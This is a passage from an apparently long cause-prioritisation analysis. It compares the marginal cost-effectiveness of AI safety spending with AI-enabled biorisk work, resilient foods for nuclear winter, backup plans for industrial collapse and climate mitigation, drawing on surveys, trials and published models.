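Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. By the participants' estimates, that would put the risk at 1.5 per cent a year. In the later survey *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people a similar question after o3's result was known, and the median was still 0.3 per cent. The two groups were different, so this doesn't prove the earlier experts wrong, but it is a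 reason to doubt that a test score should raise the estimate fivefold. The middle half of the answers also ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models attacks by one person acting alone. If AI enabled another 10 per cent of science graduates to make pathogens as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent. In the model, this adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. That implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, whereas Covid killed several times as many people.

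These figures therefore can't be used as h in the break-even equation. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people kills about one person in 80,000, which is far below even a global catastrophe. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that one laboratory-caused pandemic in 10,000 would become an existential catastrophe. At that rate, a risk of 1.5 per cent a year for ten years adds only about 0.0015 per cent to existential risk, and AI safety is the better choice for anyone who puts p above about 0.01 per cent. For the experts' 0.3 per cent a year to produce Ord's 0.3 per cent existential risk over ten years, one in ten such epidemics would have to become existential catastrophes, which seems far too high.

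The surveys are more useful for estimating how much AI multiplies the risk. The experts' answers suggest a factor of four or five, and GovAI's model suggests nearly seven. But even these multipliers may not apply to extinction risk. If AI helps more novices make known viruses, ordinary epidemics become more frequent, but a pathogen that could end humanity would probably have to be new. The risk of someone creating one depends more on what AI can do for experts.

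### What novices managed in a laboratory

The best evidence on novices is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the work of making a virus. They randomly gave 77 people access to the internet and the leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and gave the other 76 only the internet.

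Four people with AI and five without it completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better on most of the individual tasks and usually got further before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

That range makes a very large effect unlikely, but AI may still have doubled the novices' chances. If it had doubled their odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With so few successes, one or two lucky participants could swing the result, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

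The forecasters in the survey by Parry and colleagues had expected 27 per cent of the AI group to succeed. When they learned that only about 5 per cent had, their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median estimate would rise to 0.7 per cent, about twice the original 0.3 per cent. A large effect in the laboratory would therefore not multiply the risk by the same amount, because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid being caught.

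### Why test scores and laboratory results differ

AI already helps novices a lot with biology tasks done on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a 2026 study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of such tasks. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on longer tasks that combine biology with software, and the leading models match or exceed human experts.

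Some of this ability is lost when a novice uses the model. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test that o3 did so well on, experts averaged 22 per cent, novices with AI 28 per cent, and recent models working alone 55 to 61 per cent. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Laboratory work also takes physical skill, which is hard to learn from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

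Building a weapon also takes many steps, and every one of them has to succeed. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera gives the example of seven steps that each have a 50 per cent chance of success, which makes the chance of completing all seven less than 1 per cent. She concludes that help with a few steps leaves the overall odds very low. That is true, but the break-even equation depends on the relative change in the probability of success. If AI made two of the seven steps certain, that probability would rise from 0.8 to 3.1 per cent, a fourfold increase.

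Bad advice also held the novices back. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' laboratory notes and conversations with the models. On one task, 60 people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials, but only 29 used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models made several important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so a new trial could well find a larger effect.

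It may be some time before anyone knows. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. By the time the results of such a trial are published, newer models have replaced the ones tested. There also seems to be no comparable laboratory trial with trained biologists. This is a serious gap because most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* were more worried about skilled attackers than novices.

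### What the developers conclude

AI developers assess the risks of their own models before releasing them. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of one of the company's decisions, describes this threshold as the ability to replace the very specialised experts that a well-funded team would otherwise need.

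Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also decided that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. For an earlier model, Mythos 5, Anthropic called this judgement much less clear than before, and said that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

CB-1 matters most for the epidemics in the surveys, and CB-2 is closer to existential risk. Neither threshold comes with a probability, and a company may treat a model as dangerous because it can't rule the danger out. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it said it was unsure how its test results would translate into real-world help for attackers.

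Some tests also measure only what one more model adds. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether the company's new model, Beam, helped novices plan better than the already available Kimi K3 did. This comparison is a sensible way to decide whether to release Beam, but it doesn't measure how much AI has raised the risk overall. If each new model adds a little, the total increase can be large even though no single release seems to matter. The trial also tested only written plans, so it doesn't show whether anyone could have carried them out.

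### Mirror life

Mirror life is the most concrete scenario for how a biological accident could cause an existential catastrophe. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and ordinary life consistently uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against it. The viruses and predators that limit the growth of ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it either.

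If such a bacterium escaped and found enough food, it could spread through soil and water and infect many species, including crops. Living somewhere remote protects people from a disease that spreads between people, but it would protect them much less from a microbe in the environment.

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. In December 2024, a group of biologists publicly warned of the danger and argued that nobody should build one, though they thought it would take at least a decade. Ordinary research could eventually produce one without AI, but AI could make that happen sooner.

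Suppose, as an invented example, that the AI transition is ten years away and mirror life would normally become possible in 12. Mirror life then adds nothing to the risk before the transition. But if AI makes it possible in five, and each year after that carries a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, it adds 0.5 per cent over the five years left before the transition. That is more than Ord's figure for all engineered pandemics over the whole ten years.

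Preventing mirror bacteria may also be unusually cheap. Few people have a strong reason to build them, so an agreement among funders and laboratories could remove much of the risk. The agreement would have to hold in every country with the necessary skills, though, which becomes harder if AI makes those skills common.

### AI risk or biological risk?

A pandemic that someone uses AI to cause can count as either AI risk or biological risk, and the choice changes the ranking even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent from misaligned AI, 0.3 per cent from pandemics that don't involve AI, and 0.7 per cent from AI-enabled pandemics. Suppose also that AI safety and biosecurity are equally tractable and have weighted budgets of $3 billion and $370 million, with $100 million of the biosecurity money going to AI-enabled risk.

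| | AI-enabled pandemics count as biological risk | AI-enabled pandemics count as AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 10% | 10.7% |
| Biological risk | 1% | 0.3% |
| AI safety spending | $3 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Biosecurity spending | $370 million | $270 million |
| Ratio biosecurity needs to break even | 11 | 40 |
| Ratio from spending | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| Value of AI safety relative to biosecurity | 1.4 | 3.5 |

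Counting AI-enabled pandemics as AI risk instead of biological risk makes AI safety look two and a half times better relative to biosecurity. This removes more than two thirds of the biological risk but hardly changes the AI risk. The spending ratio also rises, which helps biosecurity, but not by nearly enough to compensate.

A better approach is to assign the risk to the work that reduces it. Masks, clean air and early detection help against a pandemic whether or not the attacker used AI. Research on how to stop AI systems from developing the wrong goals does much less to stop a person from misusing one. A comparison between pandemic defences and that research should therefore count AI-enabled pandemics as a biological risk. Filters that stop models from helping attackers also reduce this risk, so spending on them should count as biological spending.

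Survey figures can hide double counting. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts considered catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15 per cent, and of an AI-related one at 10 per cent. Some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Using that 10 per cent as p and then raising the biological risk to allow for AI would probably count some pandemics twice. These are also estimates of global catastrophe, so p should be lower.

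### The break-even point with a higher biological risk

The table multiplies two earlier estimates of biological risk by two, five and ten. It uses a reduction ratio of 8.1, from the weighted spending count. The middle column assumes that AI also speeds up defence and so halves the remaining risk. AI safety is the better choice when p is above the figure shown.

| Increase in h | Ord's estimate, 0.3% over ten years | Ord's estimate, with AI also helping defence | Superforecasters' estimate, 0.012% |
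|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 2 times | 4.6% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 5 times | 11% | 5.7% | 0.5% |
| 10 times | 20% | 11% | 1% |

On Ord's estimate, someone who puts p at 10 per cent should still favour AI safety if AI doubles the biological risk. A fivefold increase makes the two causes almost equal, and a tenfold increase puts biosecurity well ahead unless AI also improves defence. On the superforecasters' estimate, this person should favour AI safety in every row of the table.

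A factor of two to five fits the surveys and the trial best, although they measure smaller epidemics. Ord's figure covers a century in which biotechnology keeps improving, so it probably already includes some of AI's effect. Cotra's 2 per cent explicitly includes attacks by people who use AI, so multiplying it by this factor would count AI's effect twice.

AI can also improve defences against biological threats. The startup Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab will also work on vaccines, Hindustan Times reports. Such progress reduces the risk left for donors to work on, but it may also make their money more effective. If AI halves the remaining risk and doubles the share of it that the next dollar removes, the break-even point doesn't move. AI may also make safety research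 more productive, which would shift the comparison back towards AI safety.

The safeguards in the 2025 survey could be a particularly good use of money. Suppose existential risk follows the same pattern as the experts' estimates, so that AI raises the ten-year biological risk from 0.3 to 1.25 per cent and the safeguards reduce it to 0.4 per cent. A campaign that makes the safeguards one percentage point more likely would then remove 0.85 basis points of biological risk. If p is 10 per cent and k is 0.1, doing as much good through AI safety would cost about $23 million. If the campaign cost $5 million, it would do more than four times as much good per dollar.

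Some of that opportunity is already gone. Transformer reported in February 2026 that no American buyer or seller of synthetic DNA had to follow screening rules. By November, the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Further campaigning can only improve those rules or extend them to other countries, so additional funding may achieve less.

### Will the risk rise before it falls?

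The essay *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) gives a reason to take the tenfold increase seriously. It argues that AI speeds up all of biology, so dangerous knowledge spreads even if every model refuses to help with weapons. If people would learn how to make an extinction-level pathogen within a century without AI, and AI fits a century of progress into ten years, they could learn it by 2036. Only an AI powerful enough to control how people use that knowledge could then remove the risk.

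Ord estimates the biological risk over the next century at 1 in 30. If all of that risk falls in the ten years before the transition, the break-even p rises to about 21 per cent. Any biological risk that continues after the transition could raise p further.

One reply to the essay is that defenders in cybersecurity can use a short head start to fix weaknesses before attackers find them. A short head start helps less in biology, because even a vaccine designed in a day still has to reach billions of people. Another reply is to steer AI towards monitoring and defence. This seems more promising, but if dangerous knowledge keeps spreading, it would only slow the rise in risk.

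The strongest objection is that attacks may be rare mainly because few people want to carry them out, rather than because few know how. One commenter guessed that states have for decades been able to make a world-ending pathogen but have had no reason to. Transformer points out that the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. If motive is the main constraint, a tenfold increase in capability would raise the risk much less than tenfold. It would still raise the risk somewhat, because a few groups, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, have wanted mass death and lacked the skill to cause it.

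The essay also notes that people who think AI takeover is unlikely tend to expect AI to improve slowly, which leaves a longer period in which AI helps attackers but can't yet stop them. Suppose two people expect the transition in ten years, accept Ord's average risk, and think AI will make biology ten times as dangerous for part of that time. One puts p at 20 per cent and expects the dangerous period to last two years. The break-even p is then about 7 per cent, so AI safety is the better choice. The other puts p at 3 per cent and expects the period to last eight years. The break-even p is then about 18 per cent, so biosecurity is better by a wide margin.

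## Can preparing for nuclear war break even with AI safety work?

On Ord's estimate, nuclear war is too small an existential risk for most work on it to break even. Preparing to feed the survivors could be an exception, because it is cheap and hardly anyone does it. Denkenberger and colleagues found that the first dollars spent on this do 100 to 400 times as much good as AI safety work, and the hundred-millionth dollar three to six times as much. They assumed an AI risk of about 5 per cent and benefits lasting at least 20 years. If AI risk is higher and the AI transition comes in five years, the hundred-millionth dollar loses some or all of its advantage, but the first few million dollars may still be well spent.

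### Food without sunlight

A full-scale war between the United States and Russia would burn many cities, and the smoke could block the sun for five to ten years. The world stores only about half a year's food. Denkenberger and colleagues cite one estimate that about 90 per cent of the people who survived the war itself would die if the darkness lasted five years. The estimate assumes that countries keep trading but nobody gives aid or migrates.

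Storing enough food for everyone would be very expensive, and doing it quickly would leave millions more people malnourished today. The alternative is to produce food that needs little or no sunlight. Mushrooms grow on wood, some bacteria turn natural gas into protein, and factories can turn plant fibre into sugar. Seaweed and crops in simple greenhouses in the tropics can grow in weak light. Denkenberger and colleagues calculate that such foods could supply everyone's calories several times over. They propose spending roughly $100 million on research, pilot projects and planning. That figure excludes the cost of producing the food, which would begin only after the disaster.

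Mass starvation could do permanent damage even if many people survived. They might be unable to rebuild an advanced civilisation, because earlier generations have used up the most accessible coal, oil and ores, although landfills would still contain metals. The climate might also be less stable than it has been for the past 10,000 years. A civilisation that did recover might be more prone to totalitarian rule. If the collapse lasted long enough, a natural disaster such as an asteroid impact could kill the survivors.

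### Two versions of the same model

The comparison has one submodel for the foods and another for AI safety. Each input is a range of values. The computer draws a value from each range, calculates the gain per dollar for both, and repeats this up to 32,000 times.

Denkenberger set the inputs for the survey version, and used a survey of researchers on global catastrophes for the most speculative ones. Sandberg set the inputs for the expert version. The main averages are:

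| Input | Survey version | Expert version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of full-scale nuclear war per year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the programme averts | 30% | 20% |
| Years of benefit | 20 | 75 |
| Cost of the programme | $80 million | $40 million |

The survey version's chance of war comes from an earlier study of how a false alarm could lead the United States or Russia to launch. Denkenberger and colleagues lowered that study's estimate because 47 years had passed without such a war, and they lower it further for each future year without one. Sandberg started from the 77 years without nuclear war since 1945. The survey version leaves out deliberate attacks, and neither version includes a war with China, so the true chance could be higher.

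With these averages, the survey version has a 12 per cent chance of war over 20 years. Multiplying by the 42 per cent loss gives an expected loss of about 5 per cent of humanity's long-term potential. The programme averts 30 per cent of that, which is about 150 basis points. The same calculation for the expert version gives about 53 basis points.

Both versions also count disasters that suddenly destroy about a tenth of the world's harvest, such as a regional nuclear war or a large volcanic eruption. The survey respondents thought that such a disaster would reduce humanity's potential by 13 per cent on average, while Sandberg's figure was 0.03 per cent. These smaller disasters therefore account for roughly half the benefit in the survey version and almost none in the expert version. The survey figure is hard to believe, because one of the examples in the question was an eruption like the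 one that caused the "year without a summer" in 1816, and industrial civilisation kept growing after that.

A food plan might also make governments less afraid of nuclear war. Mikhail Gorbachev said studies of nuclear winter were one reason he reduced the Soviet arsenal. Denkenberger and colleagues allow for this by taking 4 per cent off the benefit of preparing for nuclear war in the survey version and 0.4 per cent in the expert version.

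### The AI side

Both versions use the same AI submodel, in which the average AI risk is about 5.4 per cent. This figure combines two estimates. The first multiplies a 16 per cent total existential risk over the next century by the 26 per cent share that comes from AI. The second is a direct estimate of 8 per cent and receives a third of the weight.

In the submodel, about 500 people work on AI safety by the time dangerous systems arrive. Doubling their work would avert another 3 per cent of the bad outcomes, or 0.006 per cent for each added researcher. Because returns diminish, the next researcher averts about 1.4 times that average. Each person who joins also attracts others, so one recruit today eventually adds 2.3 researchers. A career costs $6 million, so the field's 500 careers cost $3 billion in total.

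Multiplying these averages gives an estimate that one more career removes about 0.02 per cent of the AI risk, or 0.1 basis points. That comes to about 17 basis points per billion dollars. This somewhat overstates the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, because it leaves out the salaries of the people who follow the first recruit.

### What the model found

The ratios below show how much more good a dollar does when spent on the foods than on AI safety. The confidence levels for the first and last dollars come from the abstract of the published version by Denkenberger and colleagues.

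| Spending on the foods | Survey: ratio | Survey: confidence | Expert: ratio | Expert: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dollars | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |
| Average dollar | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| Last dollar of the programme | 6 | 84% | 3 | 93% |

The confidence level is the share of simulations in which the foods beat AI safety. It reflects uncertainty about the inputs but not about the model. Denkenberger and colleagues say that doubts about the model, and about anyone's ability to predict the distant future, greatly reduce their overall confidence.

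The ratios compare averages, which a few extreme simulations can dominate. In the expert version, the average inputs imply that the foods remove about 1,300 basis points per billion dollars. If that is ten times the average for AI safety, AI safety removes about 130 on average, yet 95 per cent of the AI simulations give less than 100. A few very high results must therefore be raising the AI safety average, so the foods have a larger advantage in a typical simulation than the ratios suggest.

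To test their result, Denkenberger and colleagues moved inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges until AI safety came out ahead. This took three changes in the survey version and five in the expert version. In the survey version, the yearly chance of nuclear war had to fall to about 0.005 per cent, the loss from a failed harvest to 0.005 per cent, and the share of the nuclear loss averted to 3 per cent.

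The test is less reassuring than it sounds because it applies to the first dollars, where the foods start with at least a 100-fold advantage. For the last dollar in the expert version, setting the chance of war to the test's pessimistic value of 0.018 per cent a year is alone enough to make AI safety about nine times as good as the foods. Denkenberger and colleagues also changed only the inputs for the foods, so the test doesn't show what happens if the AI risk is higher than they assumed.

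### A higher AI risk and a shorter timeline

An AI risk of 25 per cent, the middle of Cotra's range, is 4.6 times the model's average. The table shows how this change and three others, applied one after another, affect the last dollar of the programme.

| Change | Survey version | Expert version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 |
| AI risk of 25% | 1.3 | 0.65 |
| Count only futures that survive AI | 1.0 | 0.5 |
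| Benefits last five years | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| AI safety receives $15 billion in total | 1.2 | 0.16 |

The second change multiplies the benefit of the foods by the 75 per cent chance of surviving AI, which the food submodel leaves out.

Shortening the benefit period has the largest effect. The person who made the comparison said in a discussion titled *Near term focus robustness and flow through effects* that AI timelines were one reason for looking only about 20 years ahead. Sandberg's 75 years reflects how slowly industry replaces its equipment, so it includes decades in which advanced AI may already exist. If the transition to advanced AI comes in five years, the benefit falls to a quarter of its original value in the survey version and a fifteenth in the expert version.

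The last change instead favors preparing for nuclear war, because AI safety is now much less neglected. Denkenberger and colleagues assumed that the field would receive $3 billion in total, but on the weighted count it now receives about that much every year. Five years of this spending comes to $15 billion, so if returns are logarithmic, another dollar for AI safety is worth a fifth as much as in the model.

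After all four changes, the last dollar spent on the foods does slightly more good than a dollar spent on AI safety in the survey version, and about a sixth as much in the expert version. The first dollars still do about 80 times as much good as AI safety spending in the survey version and 5 times as much in the expert version. The case for starting the programme is therefore much stronger than the case for completing it. However, the estimate for the first dollars was made when the field had received less than $1 million in total, so the advantage is smaller now if the field has since received much more.

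### What the reviewers said

The Unjournal, a project that organises public reviews of research, chose this paper for its first evaluation. The three reviewers were the cost-effectiveness analyst Alex Bates, the applied probabilist Anca Hanea and the political scientist Scott Janzwood (david_reinstein, 2023, *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*). They scored the paper 40, 80 and 65 out of 100.

Bates doubted that the first dollars are worth so much. As he understood the model, the programme pays to invent a food that either works or doesn't, so all the value would come with the final dollar. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that the programme consists of separate pieces of research, planning and piloting, and that cheap early research can raise the chance of success. They have a point, since a government is better off even if it merely knows which foods to try. But the very high ratio for the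 first dollars depends on assuming logarithmic returns, and Bates noted that the team had not tested any other assumption.

He also thought the cost estimate was far too low. About $86 million was supposed to avert roughly 40 per cent of the damage from a full-scale nuclear war, but this assumed that distribution networks would still work and included no money for spreading the knowledge or supplying materials. Denkenberger and colleagues agreed that their estimate was probably low and said they had since raised it. If the true cost were five times as high, the last dollar's advantage in the survey version would fall from 6 to about 1.2, with the AI risk unchanged. The first dollars would lose much less of their advantage, because under logarithmic returns their value depends mainly on how little anyone has spent so far.

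The survey is another weakness. Only eight of the 32 researchers replied, and two of the eight had co-written the paper. Four were affiliated with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which ran the survey and could receive some of the money. Bates described the expert version as effectively another survey with one respondent, who was also an author. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that Sandberg had not seen the inputs for the survey version, though they accepted that in such a small field earlier work could have influenced everyone's estimates. The agreement between the versions is therefore weaker evidence than if independent teams had produced them.

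Bates would have preferred to compare the foods with doing nothing, because a poor estimate for AI safety can make a mediocre food programme look excellent. In their reply, Denkenberger and colleagues gave an absolute figure of about 500 basis points per billion dollars. That avoids the problem with the comparison, but the figure is 50 times the top of the range that researchers usually give for an effective project. A small, neglected programme might well do better than a typical project, but a figure this high needs stronger evidence than eight survey answers.

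Janzwood also objected that the model does not discount future benefits. Discounting matters a lot for deciding whether the programme is worth its cost, but it largely cancels out of the ranking. He worried that policymakers might think "84 per cent confidence" came from experiments or historical records.

Bates concluded that moving money from AI safety to the foods based on this paper alone would be premature. Denkenberger and colleagues said they had never aimed for such a move, and had chosen AI safety as the comparison to show that the foods deserve more funding.

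### Losing electricity instead of sunlight

A companion study, *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021), applies the same method to disasters that shut down industry. A nuclear weapon exploding high in the atmosphere can destroy electrical equipment across part of a continent. Extreme solar storms, coordinated cyber attacks and a pandemic that keeps power workers at home could also cut off electricity. Modern farms depend on industry for fertiliser, so food would run short even with normal sunlight.

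Protecting the world's electrical grids against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions would cost around $100 billion. A backup plan proposed instead would cost $30 million to $50 million. About $5 million of this would buy ten large shortwave radio stations and 4,000 receivers, enough for 80 per cent of people to reach a receiver within a day without a motor vehicle. The rest would pay for planning where people should go, and for testing and distributing instructions on how to purify water, make hand tools and turn cars into animal-drawn carts.

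The study again has two versions. One uses a poll of the audience at a 2018 effective altruism conference, and the other uses Sandberg's inputs.

| | Poll version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing nearly all industry, per year | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Long-term potential lost | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss averted | 40% | 3% |
| First dollars, compared with AI safety | 5,000 times | 20 times |
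| Last dollar, compared with AI safety | 20 times | 0.05 times |

The two versions differ 400-fold on the last dollar, so the study gives little support for funding the whole plan. It supports the first dollars better, since reversing that result took seven pessimistic inputs in the poll version and four in Sandberg's. But most of the first dollars' value again comes from logarithmic returns, and Denkenberger and colleagues estimated that the field had received less than $100,000.

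A few extreme simulations also have a large effect on the averages in Sandberg's version. On average, a dollar spent on the backup plan does only a fifth as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety, yet the plan does more good per dollar in 76 per cent of the simulations. A donor who wants to do the most good on average should still choose AI safety here.

In the EA Forum version of their study, Denkenberger and colleagues say that AI safety is more important overall and should receive more money in total. This is consistent with their results, which concern the next dollar rather than the whole budget.

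### Could a nuclear war be an existential catastrophe?

Ord's figure implies much less long-term harm from a war than either version of the model. If the chance of a full-scale war is 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in a century is about 39 per cent. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1 per cent over the same period, so a war would destroy about a quarter of 1 per cent of humanity's potential on average. Sandberg's figure is nearly 30 times as high, and the survey's is more than 160 times as high.

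Some sceptics think even Ord's estimate is much too high. One puts the yearly chance of extinction from nuclear war at about six in a trillion, less than a millionth of the yearly average that Ord's figure implies. That estimate relies heavily on past wars, none of which came close to killing everyone.

A common reply is that nobody should be so sure of one model. If someone gives Ord's figure a 1 per cent chance of being right, their average estimate rises to about one in ten million a year, roughly 17,000 times the sceptic's number. The sceptic answers that a prediction far outside historical experience may deserve much less weight than 1 per cent. That is a fair point, but humanity's history is too short to support odds of trillions to one by itself, and it doesn't include a war with thousands of nuclear weapons.

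A nuclear war could also have permanent effects without causing extinction. A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* describes a war between NATO and Russia that destroys both sides' economies and the West's supply of computer chips. China would then dominate the world as powerful AI arrived, which could make permanent totalitarian rule much more likely. The commenter considers this far more important than the risk of extinction, and the scenario does not depend on a severe nuclear winter.

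If this is the main danger, producing food without sunlight is a less useful response. It could prevent famine and some of the conflict that famine would cause, but it would not rebuild the destroyed economies or restore the balance of power. Preventing the war would avoid all of these harms.

A war could also help the AI transition by destroying chip factories, which might delay advanced AI and give safety researchers more time. But Denkenberger and colleagues point out in their reply to the reviewers that a war could also increase pressure to use autonomous systems. Nobody has modelled these effects in detail, so it is unclear whether they would raise or lower the value of preventing a war.

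### When does prevention break even?

The table adds the expert version's estimate and a higher AI risk to the earlier calculation of the largest yearly budget at which nuclear work breaks even. The calculation still assumes ten years to the transition, equal tractability and $3 billion a year for AI safety.

| Source of the nuclear estimate | Existential risk per year | Largest budget, p = 10% | Largest budget, p = 25% |
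|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 0.001% | $2.7 million | $0.9 million |
| Expert version | 0.035% | $95 million | $32 million |
| Survey version | 0.25% | $675 million | $225 million |

Denkenberger and colleagues say that preventing nuclear war already receives billions of dollars a year, even after adjusting for how relevant the spending is. If so, prevention in general does not break even in any cell of the table. With spending at $2 billion a year, it would break even on the survey version's estimate only for someone who puts p below about 4 per cent.

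Their adjustment may be too generous. The United States alone planned to spend $2 billion on nuclear non-proliferation in 2021, but much of that work aims to keep weapons and materials away from other countries and terrorists, which does little to stop a war between states that already have thousands of warheads. If effective spending on that problem is $100 million a year, prevention does much better than break even on the survey version's estimate and roughly breaks even on the expert version's when p is 10 per cent. It falls far short on Ord's estimate, so a donor who accepts that figure would need a project dozens of times more effective than the field as a whole.

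AI may also raise the chance of war before the transition. Two people 80,000 Hours interviewed in November 2025 argued that AI could set off arms races, encourage riskier nuclear postures and leave leaders dangerously little time to respond, even if it never undermines deterrence. If AI doubled the chance of war over the next ten years, every budget in the table would double. That would change the answer for a donor who accepts the expert version's estimate and puts p between 10 and 17 per cent, but not for one who accepts Ord's estimate.

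## Why does climate mitigation rarely break even?

Cutting emissions almost never reduces existential risk as cheaply as AI safety work does. The estimated existential risk from climate change is small, the world already spends about $2 trillion a year on climate change, and many people expect the AI transition to come before most of the harm. Mitigation as a whole falls short by a factor of several hundred thousand, while favourable assumptions can improve the result for climate work only about a hundredfold. Only small, neglected kinds of climate work come close to breaking even.

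### What break-even would take

Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 over a century is 0.1 per cent, or 0.01 per cent over ten years if every year is equally dangerous. With ten years to the transition and p at 10 per cent, the break-even reduction ratio is:

0.111/0.0001 = 1,111

A ratio that high would normally require a tiny budget, but climate finance totalled $2,008 billion in 2024, including $1,907 billion for mitigation, according to *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), a count by the research organisation Climate Policy Initiative. The preliminary total for 2025 is about $2,060 billion.

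AI safety receives about $3 billion on the weighted count, so with equal tractability the reduction ratio is about 0.0016. To break even, mitigation would have to be roughly 700,000 times as tractable as AI safety. If k is 0.1 for AI safety, it would have to be about 70,000 for mitigation. Even with a k of 10, doubling the spending would remove 99.9 per cent of the risk.

On these figures, spending $27 million on AI safety does as much good as removing all the existential risk that climate change poses over ten years. The world spends $27 million on climate mitigation every seven or eight minutes.

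Doubting AI risk hardly helps the case for climate mitigation. If the two problems are equally tractable, mitigation breaks even only for someone who puts AI risk (p) at about one in six million. James Fodor's estimate of AI risk is far below most others, but it is still about 30 times higher than that.

### How likely is extreme warming?

Much of the existential risk from climate change comes from the chance that warming far exceeds the central projections. In his review, What We Owe the Future's *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023), John Halstead expects about 2.7°C of warming above pre-industrial levels on current policies, with a 5 per cent chance of 4°C and well under a 1 per cent chance of 6°C. The chance of 6°C once seemed to be more than 10 per cent.

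Ord gives two reasons for the improvement. Emissions are well below the worst of the standard scenarios, and scientists have narrowed their estimate of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, used to give a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C and now gives 2.5 to 4°C. *Good news on climate change* has two authors, who disagreed about the size of the catastrophic risk but agreed that it had fallen.

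Halstead thinks a runaway greenhouse effect is the only way warming could directly kill everyone, and that there isn't enough recoverable fossil fuel to start one. He built several models of direct extinction and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time.

Recent projections are close to his. The UN Environment Programme's 2026 report projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 on current policies, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The previous year's report gave the same figure, down from 3.1°C in 2024, according to Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025). If countries keep their pledges, projected warming is 2.6°C, up from 2.3–2.5°C. Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* attributes the increase to America's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions.

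The probabilities of extreme warming are less certain than the central projections. A commenter on Ord's talk pointed out that experts have no agreed way to assign probabilities to future emissions paths, so Halstead's 5 per cent chance of reaching 4°C depends partly on his judgement about politics. If he is right, and if warming below 4°C poses no existential risk, Ord's 1 in 1,000 implies a one in 50 chance of existential catastrophe if warming reaches 4°C. If that chance were instead one in five, Ord's estimate would have to be ten times higher.

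### Are the worst cases understudied?

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers know too little about extreme warming. It cites an analysis showing that IPCC reports give warming of 3°C or more less attention than its likelihood deserves. It also finds little research on how one failure could lead to another, for example when a poor harvest causes a conflict that then cuts off trade.

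"Climate Endgame" cites a simulation in which the low clouds that shade the oceans suddenly break up, adding about 8°C of warming. According to the paper, carbon dioxide could approach the concentration needed for this by the end of the century. Halstead puts the threshold at about 1,200 parts per million, nearly three times the level when he wrote, and finds it hard to describe a plausible path to that level.

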